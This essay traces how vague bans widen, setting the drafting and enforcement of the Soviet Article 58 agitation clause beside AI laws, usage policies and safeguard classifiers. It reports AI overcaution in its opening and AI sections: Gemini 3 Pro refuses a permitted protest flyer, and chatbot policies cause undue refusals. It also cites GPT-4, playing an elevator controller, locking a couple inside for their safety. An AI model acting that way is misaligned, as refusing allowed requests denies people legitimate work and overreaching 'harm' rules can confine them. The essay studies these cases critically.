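# Article 58 and AI Content Rules: Whether Vague Bans Expand Beyond Their Stated Targets

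## Vague bans and how to tell whether they have expanded

Article 58 of the criminal code of Soviet Russia punished "counter-revolutionary" acts. Its agitation clause, Article 58-10, made anti-Soviet propaganda and agitation a crime, and by the mid-1930s courts were using it against people who told political jokes or criticised grain deliveries. Shkarevsky (2024), in *Special Collegium Activities on Certain Categories of Cases (1934–1938)*, describes a trial of May 1935 in which a regional court in Chelyabinsk, in the Urals, sentenced collective farmers to between three and ten years for comparing their farm to bondage and serf labour. (A higher court set the verdict aside and ordered a new investigation.)

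*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), by the Oversight Board, describes a much milder episode. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro for a protest flyer against the King of Thailand. The model refused, citing Thai laws against insulting the monarchy, even though the request came from an address in Australia.

Nobody went to prison over a flyer, and the two cases may be too different to compare closely. But both raise the suspicion that a loosely worded ban on something bad ("agitation", "harmful content", "misuse") will in time cover things its drafters never said they wanted to stop. The question is whether that suspicion is right about AI laws, the rules that AI companies write for their customers, and the behaviour of the models. Answering it takes care with words, because people use "vague" for several defects and "expansion"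 for several kinds of event.

### Vagueness, overbreadth and discretion

Take an invented clause from an election law:

> Nobody may post harmful or anonymous messages about an election, and the commission may fine those who do.

Suppose the legislators who passed the clause told the public that they wanted to stop fake notices sending voters to the wrong polling place. A ban's stated target is the conduct that lawmakers publicly said they meant to stop. Here that is the fake notices, but the clause covers much more.

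"Harmful" is vague, meaning that its limits are unclear. It plainly covers the fake notice and not a reminder to bring identification, but sensible people would disagree about a cruel cartoon of a candidate, or a true report that keeps voters at home. The Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025) lists several vague clauses that American courts have struck down, including a ban on gathering on sidewalks "in a manner annoying to persons passing by" and a ban on remaining anywhere "with no apparent purpose". A word like "harmful" also creates an elastic category, a prohibited class whose wording lets an enforcer bring in new conduct without changing the text. The commission can decide next year, without a vote by legislators, that cartoons count as harmful.

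"Anonymous" has a different defect. Anyone can tell whether a message carries a name, but the word covers a nurse who posts an unsigned joke and a clerk who reports ballot-stuffing, as well as the forger. Lawyers call this overbreadth, meaning that a rule covers too much. In American law, "too much" means speech or conduct that the constitution protects, and the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972) that even a precise law can be overbroad.

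The word "may" gives the commission discretion over whether to enforce. Officials can have that discretion even when a rule is clear. A speed limit is very clear, but an officer can still stop one speeding driver and let another go. The facts of *Grayned* include another example. In 1969 about 200 people demonstrated outside a high school in Rockford, Illinois, over the grievances of its Black students, and police arrested 40 of them. Officers testified that they had no way of picking out anyone in particular, yet they apparently arrested only men. The Court did not examine the arrests because the defendant had challenged only the wording of the city's ordinances.

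These defects make each other worse. When a rule is vague, whoever decides whether to enforce it also decides what it means, and the Court objected that vague laws hand "basic policy matters" to policemen, judges and juries. But drafters may reasonably prefer a broad standard when they cannot foresee future circumstances, as He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that how well this works depends on whether institutions exist to guard against bad interpretations.

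### Three forms of expansion

Textual expansion occurs when lawmakers widen a ban by openly amending its wording. If the legislature adds "or misleading" after "harmful", the election clause has expanded in this way, and two dated copies of the law are enough to prove it. Deleting words can also widen a ban. Rockford's ordinance against picketing near schools at first exempted peaceful labour picketing, but the city removed that exemption in November 1971.

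Interpretive expansion occurs when a ban's wording stays the same but is read more broadly. Showing it requires either early and late decisions under the same text or an instruction telling enforcers to treat new conduct as covered. Courts differ greatly in how broadly they will read a phrase. In a case that the Supreme Court recalled in *Grayned*, Louisiana's courts had read a general ban on breaching the peace to cover whatever might "agitate" or "disquiet" people, which allowed the state to punish someone merely for expressing unpopular views. Illinois's highest court, by contrast, read a Chicago ordinance against any "diversion tending to disturb the peace" to allow convictions only where violence was imminent.

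It is harder to tell whether a ban has expanded when an AI model applies it. He and colleagues observe that a model trained on the principle "minimize harm" might count only physical injury as harm in one exchange and include damage to feelings or reputations in the next. They also describe a dialogue in which GPT-4 played an elevator controller bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. When told of a virus outbreak and a lockdown, the model shut a couple in the elevator for their own safety. That is a very broad reading of "harm", but it does not show expansion, which requires a narrower reading at an earlier time. A model that switches back and forth between readings is inconsistent, which is a different problem. A researcher also cannot settle the matter by asking the model for its reasons, as one might consult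 a judge's written opinion. The Oversight Board warns that models' explanations of their refusals are not a reliable guide to what caused them.

Anticipatory expansion occurs when people, companies or models avoid more than the rule forbids. Under the election clause, a newspaper might drop its cartoonist for the whole campaign even though the commission has never fined anyone for a cartoon. The Supreme Court has said that uncertain laws lead citizens to "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than clear ones would. Evidence is hard to gather because speech that people withhold leaves no court record. Researchers have to look for lawful speech that stopped, or for company filters that are stricter than the law requires.

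With AI models, researchers can look for over-refusal, which is a model's refusal of a request that the written rules allow. This evidence is easier to get for models because anyone can compare the request and the refusal with the rule. The cause is harder to establish. A model may refuse because its developer trained it to be cautious about a rule, or because of a bias in its training data unrelated to the rule. Only refusals caused by the developer's caution are anticipatory expansion in any useful sense.

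One common event fits none of these forms. If the commission fines the nurse for her unsigned joke, it has gone beyond the stated target without reinterpreting any word, since "anonymous" covered her from the start. The fault lies with the drafters and with the commission's choice to enforce, so calling it interpretive expansion would blame the wrong people.

### Counting cases, and a five-part test

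Enforcement figures alone cannot prove that a ban has expanded. Soviet special courts prosecuted 14,470 people under the agitation clause in 1935, and Shkarevsky reports a rise of about a fifth the following year. Judges may have been reading the clause more broadly, but more people may also have been saying things it had always covered, or the police may have been monitoring speech more closely.

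Suppose fines under the election clause rise from 100 to 200 in a year. If all 200 are for fake polling notices, the ban has not expanded, even though fines for the targeted conduct have doubled. If 100 are for notices and 100 are for cartoons, which the commission used to treat as outside the clause, the ban has expanded. If fines instead fall to 80, with 40 for cartoons, the ban has still expanded. Expansion depends on what the fines are for, so somebody has to read the cases as well as count them.

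Comparisons are cleaner with AI models because a researcher can hold the request constant. The Oversight Board used a fixed set of prompts and changed only the country and the leader or institution, so differences in refusals could not come from users making worse requests. But the Board ran all its queries in March 2026, so its comparison between countries cannot show growth over time.

Five questions, asked of each ban in turn, separate expansion from the things that resemble it:

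1. What was the stated target? Preambles, speeches and press releases are the usual evidence. If the authors announced a wide aim, later wide use is no expansion, however unpleasant it may be. For the principles that developers use to train models the answer can be elusive, since He and colleagues find that these come with nothing like a legislative history.
2. What did the ban later catch? The answer should be particular acts with dates, and it should include acts that people avoided for fear of the rule.
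3. Did the words change in between? If they did, the expansion is at least partly textual. If they did not, either somebody read or anticipated them more widely or the text was overbroad from the start.
4. Who decided? It might be a legislature, a police officer, an appeal court, a company's policy staff or a piece of software, and the answer bears on whether anyone could have reversed the decision.
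5. Did anything contract? Courts overturn convictions, legislatures repeal clauses and companies loosen rules, and an inquiry that looks only for growth will miss all of it.

Restrictions on AI content do sometimes loosen. The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* (2025) reports that the organisation examined six leading AI systems in February 2024 and found that broad, vague rules often led to undue restrictions. When it updated the work in April 2025, some of the models had become more open.

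Rockford is a convenient test case. Besides the picketing ordinance, the city had one against noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school in session. The target stated in its preamble was the protection of schools. A jury convicted Richard Grayned under it for his part in the demonstration, though witnesses flatly disagreed about whether the demonstrators had disrupted anything. The Supreme Court called the question close but upheld the noise ordinance, on the understanding that Illinois's courts would confine it to actual or imminent disruption. With its wording unchanged, the ban did not expand and perhaps narrowed slightly. The Court struck down the version of the picketing ordinance in force at Grayned's arrest because it denied equal protection, but the city had already widened the text by then.

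### The legality test

The five questions concern what happened to a ban, but courts and human-rights bodies also apply a legality test to its wording. The test requires that a restriction be clear enough for people to foresee what it forbids. The American version is the void-for-vagueness doctrine, for which *Grayned* gives three reasons: people deserve fair warning, enforcers without explicit standards will act arbitrarily, and uncertainty near protected speech deters people from lawful expression. The Supreme Court now treats the limits on enforcers as the more important part, according to the Congressional Research Service. International law has a similar requirement in Article 19 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), a treaty that permits restrictions on expression only if they are "provided by law" and necessary for listed aims such as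 national security or the rights of others. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011), an authoritative reading of that article, explains that a rule counts as "law" only if it is public, is precise enough for people to regulate their conduct by it, and does not give unfettered discretion to those who apply it. The Committee adds that states may apply a restriction only for the purposes for which they prescribed it, which comes close to prohibiting expansion beyond the stated target. "Condemned to the use of words, we can never expect mathematical certainty," Justice Marshall wrote in *Grayned*, and American courts set a high bar for voiding a law. They may not apply it consistently. *Vagueness as Impossibility*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that at worst the Court seems to draw the line between vague and clear at random. A clear but overbroad law can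 also pass the legality test, because necessity is a separate requirement.

### AI laws, usage policies and safeguard classifiers

Rules about AI content carry very different kinds of force. A state's AI law can impose fines or prison, and a judge can strike it down where courts are independent. Article 19 applies to it directly if the state has joined the treaty.

A usage policy is a company's contractual rules on what customers may do with its AI models. The usual penalty for breaking it is loss of access. Article 19 does not bind private companies directly. The Future of Free Speech's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2023) acknowledges this but still uses the article as a benchmark for chatbot policies. The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, however, give companies a responsibility to respect human rights. Calvet-Bademunt, a researcher at The Future of Free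 Speech, goes further in *Position: AI Usage Policies Should Be Aligned with International Human Rights Law* (2026), describing usage policies as a form of "private speech governance". He compared eight leading providers' disinformation rules, as of 21 January 2026, with the requirements of Article 19, and vague prohibitions were among the recurring faults he found.

A safeguard classifier is a separate model that screens requests or outputs and blocks those it scores as prohibited. Developers can build one with OpenAI's Moderation API, which *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) describes as a service that classifies potentially harmful inputs or outputs. A classifier does not punish anyone, but it is stronger than a law in one respect, because it acts on every message that scores above its cut-off, while a law mostly acts afterwards on the people the authorities catch. An engineer who lowers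 the cut-off widens the ban in practice without changing the published policy.

A model's own training can also cause it to refuse. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, one copy of a model criticises draft answers against a randomly chosen written principle, another revises them, and the developer trains a new model on the revisions. To a user, a refusal caused by training can look much like a block by a classifier. The Oversight Board switched off the cloud hosts' optional safety filters before sending its prompts, so those filters cannot explain the refusal to write about the Thai king.

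## How Article 58 was drafted, 1922–1934

Until June 1922, Russia's Bolshevik government had no criminal code and relied on decrees and revolutionary tribunals. A decree of April 1919 let the tribunals choose any penalty, guided by the facts of the case and their "revolutionary conscience". *Государственные преступления в 20-30е гг* (Dmitrieva, 2025), a Moscow State University student paper on state crimes in the 1920s and 1930s, collects these early decrees and much of the later legislation. Dmitrieva wants to rebut the "myth" that Soviet leaders used this part of the law as a tool of dictatorship, so her admissions about its loose wording are stronger evidence than a critic's would be.

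Soviet courts had spent four years judging cases by "revolutionary conscience", so any written list of offences restrained them, at least in principle. But Lenin personally helped write the list, and he did not want it to restrain the courts very much.

### Lenin's instructions

On 15 May 1922, while the legislature was considering the draft code, Lenin wrote to Dmitry Kursky, the People's Commissar for Justice, proposing to extend the death sentence to "all forms of activity by the Mensheviks, S.R.s and so on" (*Addendum to the Draft Preamble*, 1937). The Mensheviks and the S.R.s, or Socialist Revolutionaries, were rival socialist parties. Lenin wanted the wording to identify their activities with the struggle of the "international bourgeoisie", meaning foreign capitalists who bribed newspapers and worked for war, against Soviet Russia. Such a law would read as a ban on helping foreign enemies,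 and the note showing that Lenin meant it for Russian socialists stayed unpublished until 1937.

Two days later Lenin sent Kursky a draft article. In the covering letter, *Letter To D. I. Kursky* (written in 1922, published in 1924), he wrote that the courts should not promise to end terror, meaning the state's violence against its opponents, but should "legalise it as a principle". He wrote that the article had to be "formulated in the broadest possible manner", because only revolutionary law and revolutionary conscience could settle how far terror should go. Lenin wanted the people applying the law, rather than its text, to set the limits.

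The letter contains alternative wordings that differ in important ways. Variant 1 covers propaganda or agitation whose object is to assist the international bourgeoisie. Variant 2 covers agitation that "objectively serves" the bourgeoisie's interests, and a marginal alternative, 2b, changes this to "serves or is likely to serve".

A Menshevik printer who hates the foreign powers but publishes an attack on the government's food policy would be innocent under Variant 1, because he was not trying to help anyone abroad. Under Variant 2, a court could ignore his intent and ask whether the article in fact helped the enemy. Under 2b, the article need not have helped at all, as long as a judge thought it probably would. Each variant carried the death penalty, which a court could commute to prison or deportation if it found mitigating circumstances.

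Lawmakers adopted only some of Lenin's recommendations. The editors of Lenin's collected works say that the revised code used them in Articles 57, 58, 61 and 70. Article 70, as translated in *First Soviet Criminal Code* (1922), punished agitation "intended to assist the international bourgeoisie", which is much closer to Variant 1 than to Variant 2. The penalty was banishment or at least three years in prison instead of death, but anyone who returned from banishment without permission faced execution, as Lenin had also requested. The Russian may be looser than the English translation. Article 57 uses a similar phrase about helping the bourgeoisie, and the words Dmitrieva quotes from it literally mean "acts in the direction of helping", which leaves more room for argument about purpose.

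### The 1922 code

When the code came into force on 1 June 1922, Article 58 covered only armed uprisings and seizures of power. Article 57 defined counter-revolution, and Articles 69 to 73 covered speech offences.

Some of the most elastic wording was in the code's general part, which governed every offence. Article 6 defined a crime as "any socially dangerous act or omission" that threatened the foundations of the Soviet system or its legal order. This definition did not require that any article forbid the act. Under the analogy principle in Article 10, a judge who found an act dangerous but missing from the code was to punish the defendant under the article "most closely approximating, in gravity and in kind" what he had done. Soviet courts kept this power until the reforms of 1958.

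Analogy is a stronger tool for a prosecutor than vague wording because he can concede that nothing in the code covers the defendant's conduct and still win. Neither precise drafting nor a defence lawyer's close reading of the code protects against that. According to the Soviet jurist A. A. Piontkovsky, whom Dmitrieva quotes, analogy under the 1922 code was first used in counter-revolutionary cases.

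Article 57 originally covered "any act" aimed at overthrowing Soviet power, and acts to help the hostile part of the international bourgeoisie. The English translation in the *First Soviet Criminal Code* can easily mislead readers because it comes from a British edition of 1925 and includes later additions. By then the article covered "overthrowing, undermining or weakening" Soviet power. It also had a second paragraph, on acts that were "not directly aimed at" those ends but that the person committing them knew endangered the revolution's basic political or economic gains. Dmitrieva dates that paragraph to 1923. She also quotes Nikolai Krylenko, a senior Soviet justice official, calling in the same year for "elasticity" in punishment. The additions expanded the text of the article about a year after the code took effect.

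Article 57 carried no penalty of its own. One contemporary, A. S. Tager, objected that its phrase "any act" let courts punish conduct that the rest of the code left alone. Dmitrieva replies that they very rarely used the definition by itself and usually cited it to support a charge under another article. For speech there were four of these:

- Article 69 covered propaganda and agitation in the form of a call to overthrow Soviet power, whether by violence or treachery, by "active or passive opposition" to the government, or by mass refusal of military or tax duties.
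- Article 70 covered agitation to help the international bourgeoisie.
- Article 72 covered counter-revolutionary literature, including preparing or storing it for distribution.
- Article 73 covered inventing and spreading, with counter-revolutionary intent, false rumours or "unconfirmed news" that might cause panic or discredit the authorities.

These are broad, but they have limits. Article 69 required a call to do something. It also provided that if the prosecution could not prove counter-revolutionary intent, a person who had urged others to disobey official orders faced only the penalties of Article 83, in the chapter on ordinary offences against public administration.

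### The text of 1927

A new Russian criminal code in 1926 grouped the counter-revolutionary crimes under Article 58 but at first barely changed the speech offences. *Anti-Soviet Agitation and Propaganda*, by the Ukrainian organisation Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group (KHPG), traces how the four articles of 1922 became four separate points of Article 58 and later a single clause, 58-10. The merger came with an all-Union statute on state crimes of 25 February 1927, which the Russian republic added to its own code that June.

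The new definition, 58-1, covered any act directed at the "overthrow, undermining or weakening" of Soviet power (translated from the German text in *Artikel 58 des Strafgesetzbuches der RSFSR*). It extended the same protection to the country's external security and to the "economic, political and national achievements" of the revolution. It also covered acts against other workers' states outside the Soviet Union.

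The agitation clause, as quoted in KHPG's *Articles 58-1*, punished agitation and propaganda that contained a call to "overthrow, undermine, or weaken Soviet power" or to commit certain other counter-revolutionary crimes. It went on to cover the "dissemination or production or possession of literature of the same content". Set beside the articles it replaced, it looks like this:

| | 1922 code | Article 58-10 (1927) |
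|---|---|---|
| What the speaker urges | Overthrow, by listed means | Overthrow, undermining or weakening, by any means, or certain other counter-revolutionary crimes |
| Literature | Distribution, or preparation and storage for distribution | Distribution, production or possession |
| False rumours | A separate offence | Not mentioned |
| If intent is not proven | Lighter penalties for calls to disobey and for rumours | No lighter penalty in the clause |
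| Minimum prison term | Three years for agitation, one year for literature, six months for rumours | Six months |
| Death penalty | For agitation in war or popular disturbance | Also under martial law, or where the speaker used religious or national prejudices |

The biggest change is probably the addition of the word "weaken". Very few remarks at a village meeting call for overthrow, but almost any organised reluctance to do what officials want can weaken them a little. The change on literature is nearly as large, because from 1927 the prosecution no longer had to show that a man with a forbidden pamphlet meant to pass it on, as it had in 1922.

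The lower minimum must have helped some defendants, but it also made the clause usable against minor offenders. A judge who would hesitate to give three years of strict isolation for a careless speech might not hesitate to give six months. He could also give much more. Under all-Union principles adopted in 1924, the law set only a minimum sentence for crimes against the Soviet order and only a maximum for all other crimes, so the only upper limit was the general one on imprisonment, then ten years.

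Not every change widened the law. The revisions also dropped the words about rumours and the 1923 paragraph on acts not directly aimed at counter-revolution.

Other clauses extended liability beyond the speaker. Article 58-12 made it a crime not to report a counter-revolutionary offence, with a minimum sentence of six months, so a neighbour who heard agitation and kept quiet could be prosecuted too. Article 58-14, added in June 1927, covered "counter-revolutionary sabotage", which meant deliberately neglecting one's duties, or deliberately carrying them out carelessly, in order to weaken the government. Its penalties ranged from a year in prison to execution.

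In June 1934 the legislature added treason clauses, which the Russian republic put into its code in July. They covered spying, betraying secrets, going over to the enemy and fleeing abroad. The penalty was death, or ten years' imprisonment for civilians with mitigating circumstances. A traitor's relatives were also liable, and KHPG notes that this applied even if they had known nothing about the treason. Dmitrieva adds that it was enough to have lived with the traitor or depended on him financially. This rule was horrible but not vague, since lawmakers had written it openly into the law and nobody had to stretch its wording to apply it.

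### What the defendant had to intend

The 1923 paragraph had at least required that the defendant know what his act endangered. When lawmakers removed it in 1927, they seemed to return to a narrower rule, under which an act was counter-revolutionary only if it had a counter-revolutionary purpose. Ukraine's government wanted the statute to say this outright, but according to Dmitrieva, neither the legislature nor the commission working on the text agreed.

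The Supreme Court of the USSR then decided the question the other way. Dmitrieva dates the ruling to 26 July 1927, but a law weekly printed it early in 1928 as a clarification from the court's eighteenth plenary session, which may be why the ruling is also dated to that year. The court counted an act as counter-revolutionary even if the defendant had no counter-revolutionary purpose, as long as he knowingly accepted the result or merely "should have foreseen" that the consequences would be socially dangerous.

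A warehouse manager might let grain rot to hurt the government, might know that it would rot and not care, or might never think about the leaking roof, though a competent manager would have. The third case is negligence, which the 1923 paragraph would not have covered because it required knowledge. The court therefore read the new, shorter text more broadly than the longer text that lawmakers had just cut. This is the clearest case of interpretive expansion in the drafting history, although the rejection of Ukraine's amendment suggests that many lawmakers did not mind.

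Even earlier, the purpose requirement had not reliably protected defendants. In a case reported in 1924, a Moscow court sentenced Abramovich to death, and an amnesty reduced the sentence to ten years. An appeal panel found no counter-revolutionary aim and moved the case to a lesser charge, but the full court restored the original verdict. Jurists remained confused after the ruling. Dmitrieva finds a 1939 textbook that accepts indirect intent for counter-revolutionary crimes but also requires a counter-revolutionary purpose for every one of them.

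A draft code prepared under Krylenko around 1930, which never became law, would have gone further still. It covered acts "consciously directed" at overthrowing or weakening the dictatorship of the proletariat or "objectively contributing" to it, wording very close to Lenin's Variant 2. On 31 December 1938 the Supreme Court partly narrowed Article 58 by requiring proof of a counter-revolutionary purpose for economic undermining, the destruction of property and sabotage, but not for agitation.

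### A farmer's complaint under each text

Suppose a farmer says at a village meeting in autumn that the grain quota is too high, that the village will go hungry by spring, and that whoever set the quota has never farmed.

Under the code as first enacted in 1922, the agitation article does not cover what he said, because he has described a quota and insulted an official but has not called for anything. The translation in *From the Criminal Code of the RSFSR*, made from a 1923 edition, has "instigation" instead of "call", and he has not instigated anything either. Article 70 applies only if a prosecutor can show that he meant to help foreign capitalists. (Lenin's Variant 2b would have been far more dangerous to him, since talk of hunger is "likely to serve" an enemy.) Article 72 does not apply because he has written nothing down.

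In 1922, his main problem is the article on rumours. "We will go hungry by spring" is unconfirmed news, and it may well discredit the authorities. He faces at least six months if the court finds counter-revolutionary intent, and the court can impose three months of compulsory labour even if it does not. If the court decides that this article does not fit, it can punish him by analogy under the nearest one.

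If he adds, "So let none of us deliver," he is calling for action, arguably a mass refusal to pay a tax, since peasants then paid a tax in grain. To convict him under Article 69, which carries at least three years, the court must still treat the refusal as a means of overthrowing Soviet power. If it cannot prove counter-revolutionary intent, it has to fall back on Article 83.

The 1927 text drops the rumour offence, so the farmer's forecast of hunger is no longer a crime in itself. His original complaint still contains no call to weaken Soviet power, and on a literal reading he should go free. But the prosecutor now needs a much shorter argument. He can say that telling neighbours a quota is unjust encourages them to hold back grain, and that missing grain weakens Soviet power. A Soviet commentary defined the revolution's "economic achievements" as control over the country's economic life,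 which obviously includes grain quotas. If the farmer protests that he only wanted a fair quota, the prosecutor can cite the Supreme Court's ruling that he should have foreseen the consequences.

If the speaker adds "let none of us deliver", the case is easy, because he has made a call and nobody has to connect it with overthrow. A copy of a letter making the same complaint, kept in his drawer, can be a second offence if a court finds the same sort of call in it. The neighbours who listened may have a duty to report him.

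Courts sometimes ruled in the defendant's favour. Dmitrieva describes a man, identified only as S., who was convicted after proposing at a meeting of traders that they go together to the finance office and ask for lower taxes. In a decision published in 1924, the Supreme Court quashed the conviction because his proposal did not threaten or insult the authorities.

In a contrasting Ukrainian case of 1929, police used the republic's equivalent of the agitation clause to accuse Fedot Liman of urging peasants not to pay the agricultural tax. Dmitrieva thinks that this alone would have been a lesser offence against public administration. She defends the conviction because the file also records him as saying that the government was "Jewish" and that everyone must rise together to be rid of it. The police wrote that record, so it deserves some suspicion, but they evidently thought a call to rise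 up was worth including.

### How much of the later growth was intended?

When courts of the mid-1930s convicted people for jokes and grumbling, they were to a considerable extent doing what the law's drafters had asked judges to do. Lenin asked for the broadest possible wording and explained why in a letter that anyone could read from 1924 onward. Lawmakers themselves added the phrase "undermining or weakening". It is therefore hard to say without qualification that the ban on counter-revolution had expanded beyond what its drafters intended.

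How much of this counts as expansion depends on which target is the baseline. The public target was the foreign bourgeoisie and its agents, and a farmer complaining about his quota is very far from that. He is closer to the target in Lenin's private note, but that note named members of organised parties, not people who were fed up with grain deliveries. If the target was anything that might weaken Soviet power, it arguably included him from the start. That last reading seems too generous to the drafters, since nothing could count as expansion beyond so wide a target.

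Article 58 also expanded in ways that its drafting does not explain. The jurist S. Mokrinsky observed in 1926 that words wear out more slowly than the content they cover. In 1929, as the state forced peasants into collective farms, another writer, N. Nemtsev, described a "complete re-evaluation" of what police and courts treated as the marks of a counter-revolutionary crime, although the definition in 58-1 had not changed since 1927. The agitation clause was broad, but it still required a call to do something, so a court that convicted a man for merely complaining had to read such a call into his words.

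## How the agitation clause was enforced, 1934–1938

In July 1934 the Soviet leadership moved most political trials from the secret police to the courts. Until then the secret police, the OGPU, had sentenced many of their own prisoners. The reform merged the OGPU into a new People's Commissariat of Internal Affairs, the NKVD, which continued to investigate political crimes. New panels of judges, called special collegiums, tried the cases inside the existing regional and supreme courts. According to historian Oleg Khlevniuk's *The History of the Gulag* (2004), in the Stalin Digital Archive, officials justified the change partly by arguing that socialism should borrow the best achievements of "bourgeois" law.

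The largest growth in court cases under the agitation clause in these years therefore followed a reform that was supposed to strengthen the courts.

### Judges and investigators

A special collegium consisted of a presiding judge and two members. The Russian republic had 42 of them by mid-1935. Former NKVD officers presided over most of them, Shkarevsky finds, and local justice departments supplied the other judges. In 1937, only 6.3% of the presiding judges and 10.3% of the members had any specialised legal education. The regional court in Stalingrad also used serving NKVD employees as part-time judges, who then ruled on cases their own agency had investigated, a practice inspectors called impermissible.

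Investigators routinely used physical and psychological pressure, and they forged evidence. Most hearings were closed to the public, only lawyers on an approved list could defend the accused, and judges often heard no witnesses. *Soviet Criminal Justice and the Great Terror* (Solomon 1987) describes the special collegium in Smolensk as a second-class body that heard cases in the hall of a cramped courthouse and had no budget for paying witnesses. Some members of the Smolensk court considered it a dumping ground for incompetent colleagues.

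Even so, these judges gave the NKVD's cases some scrutiny. Before each trial they held a preparatory session to weed out badly investigated cases. In 1935 the Chelyabinsk collegium sent back about a fifth of its cases for more investigation, and only 16% of those returned to the court. Some of the other defendants may have gone free, and some may have ended up before another body. The collegium acquitted about 5% of the people it tried.

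### What counted as agitation

On 1 December 1934 an assassin shot Sergei Kirov, the party leader in Leningrad. Stalin drafted an emergency law on terrorism within hours, and agitation cases began to multiply, many over what people had said about the murder. Agitation made up 58.1% of the special collegiums' cases in 1935 and more than 80% in the first quarter of 1936. The collegiums charged 14,470 people under the clause in 1935 and sentenced 17,209 in 1936.

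Shkarevsky says that the courts read the clause "extremely broadly" and lists the conduct that they brought under it:

- approving of Kirov's murder or of the deaths of other leaders
- criticising collective farms, grain deliveries or state loans
- passing on political jokes, verses or comic songs
- treating a leader's portrait in a way that a court could call desecration, such as hanging it in a lavatory
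- spreading rumours or "slanderous" information about the Soviet Union, which included asking foreign organisations for help
- praising Trotsky or other leaders of the opposition
- religious agitation, and talk about accidents, disasters or the expulsion of "alien elements" from the big cities

The clause required a call to action, which jokes seldom contain. Rumours show even more clearly how its interpretation expanded. Lawmakers had dropped the separate offence of spreading rumours in 1927, but courts were now punishing it as agitation without any new wording to justify doing so. The broad reading may predate 1935, however, since the secret police had already arrested about 100,000 people for agitation in 1931, at the height of the drive to force peasants into collective farms.

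Chelyabinsk farmers received sentences of up to ten years for comparing their collective farm to serfdom while discussing how they lived. One complaint in the file was "I work, but I eat grass." The special collegium of Russia's Supreme Court set the verdict aside.

In another case, a teacher named only as B., who was also a village correspondent for the press, wrote to the head of the Gorky regional party committee in June 1936, accusing several regional officials of covering up crimes by the leaders of his district. That December the regional court sentenced him to two years in prison, although he had complained privately to the official responsible for handling such complaints. The Supreme Court's collegium closed the case.

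Some defendants faced much more serious accusations. In June 1936 the Chelyabinsk court convicted six people of belonging to a Trotskyist terrorist group, storing its literature and planning to lead an uprising if war came. All six confessed, which is weak evidence of guilt given how the NKVD obtained confessions. The court applied the agitation clause and the clause on counter-revolutionary organisations, and sentenced some of the six to only two or three years. The agitation clause covered both an alleged plot to remove the country's leaders and a schoolteacher's letter, sometimes with similar sentences.

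### Did sentences become harsher?

The surviving figures suggest that sentences became lighter during 1936, even as the number of people convicted remained high. This table groups the figures that Shkarevsky took from the archives:

| Sentence under the agitation clause | 1935 (appealed cases only) | First half of 1936 | Second half of 1936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 60 (0.7%) | 1 | 1 |
| Ten years | 934 (11%) | 548 (6%) | 297 (4%) |
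| Five to ten years | 3,833 (47%) | 3,748 (42%) | 3,042 (37%) |
| Shorter prison terms | 3,150 (38%) | 4,635 (51%) | 4,729 (58%) |
| Corrective labour or other measures | 218 (3%) | 69 (1%) | 139 (2%) |
| People sentenced | 8,195 | 9,001 | 8,208 |

The figures for 1935 and 1936 are hard to compare because those for 1935 include only people whose cases went to appeal. People with longer sentences had more reason to appeal, so 1935 may look harsher than it was. The two halves of 1936 are comparable, and the share of people sentenced to at least five years fell from 48% in the first half to 41% in the second. Shkarevsky reports that court practice had hardened in the second half of 1935. Sentencing most likely became harsher after Kirov's murder and then partly eased during 1936.

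Enforcement had eased by Soviet standards, but sentences were still long. Judges rarely imposed the clause's six-month minimum, and only about 3% of those sentenced in 1936 got two years or less. A remark usually brought a sentence of between two and ten years.

### Acquittals as political errors

Inspectors who examined the special collegiums in 1935 and 1936 complained that judges were letting too many people off. Some judges had dismissed insults to party leaders as "philistine moods and chatter" because the speaker had made them at a family evening or a private party, and had settled for a warning. Others called what they heard "grumbling", or threw out testimony because the witness had a personal score to settle. In July 1936 the regional court in Omsk acquitted a man accused of Trotskyist agitation on the ground that his remarks about Trotsky were reminiscences of the Civil War. (Trotsky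 had led the Red Army in it.)

The inspectors noted, evidently with alarm, that acquittals had risen from 13.2% in the first quarter to 16.6% in the second and 30.2% in the third. Shkarevsky gives no year for these figures, but they are probably from 1935, because the other cases he cites from the same Chelyabinsk file date from 1935 and early 1936. The 30.2% figure is not a reliable national acquittal rate, because it is hard to reconcile with Chelyabinsk's 5% and the inspectors were discussing closed cases as well as acquittals.

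The inspectors described the acquittals as opportunist "distortions" of the party's political line that led people to underestimate the danger of counter-revolution. They blamed "dulled" vigilance and a purely formal approach to checking the evidence, in effect faulting judges for asking whether the evidence was sound. They expected verdicts to support a campaign, so they treated an acquittal as a failure of political judgment even if the witnesses were unreliable. The Supreme Court's collegium planned to call in agitation cases regularly to find and correct such "errors".

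Nikolai Krylenko, who had called for "elasticity" in punishment in 1923 and was now People's Commissar of Justice, described the pressure on judges in a letter to Stalin of 31 March 1936, which Khlevniuk quotes. He wrote that NKVD staff took offence when a prosecutor or court closed one of their cases. They would ask about the political attitude of the people responsible and accuse them of "liberalism toward the class enemy", and the party might then punish them. Judges risked their careers and perhaps their freedom by acquitting a farmer, but only a reversal on appeal by wrongly convicting him. These incentives would tend to produce convictions in doubtful cases however carefully lawmakers had worded the clause.

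Shkarevsky concludes that the judges fell into two groups. Some quietly resisted the policy, and others tried to outdo it.

### The warnings of spring 1936

Krylenko wrote to Stalin because he thought convictions for agitation had gone too far. He proposed that a remark such as "the Soviet regime leads to the demise of the collective farmers" should be prosecuted only if the speaker had a counter-revolutionary past or was openly hostile. He wanted the party's Central Committee to instruct both the NKVD and the courts, because an order that came only from state bodies and went only to judges would not work.

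Two days later, on 2 April 1936, the Commissariat of Justice issued its own directive against overbroad use of the clause. On 16 April Andrei Vyshinsky, the chief prosecutor of the USSR, sent Stalin and Molotov, the head of the government, a top-secret letter with much more evidence. His staff and others had reviewed 800 agitation cases that had reached the highest courts. He reported that the prosecution or conviction was improper in 30–35% of them. He blamed "an overly broad interpretation" of the law by the NKVD, prosecutors and courts, along with crude investigation and officials' reluctance to drop cases.

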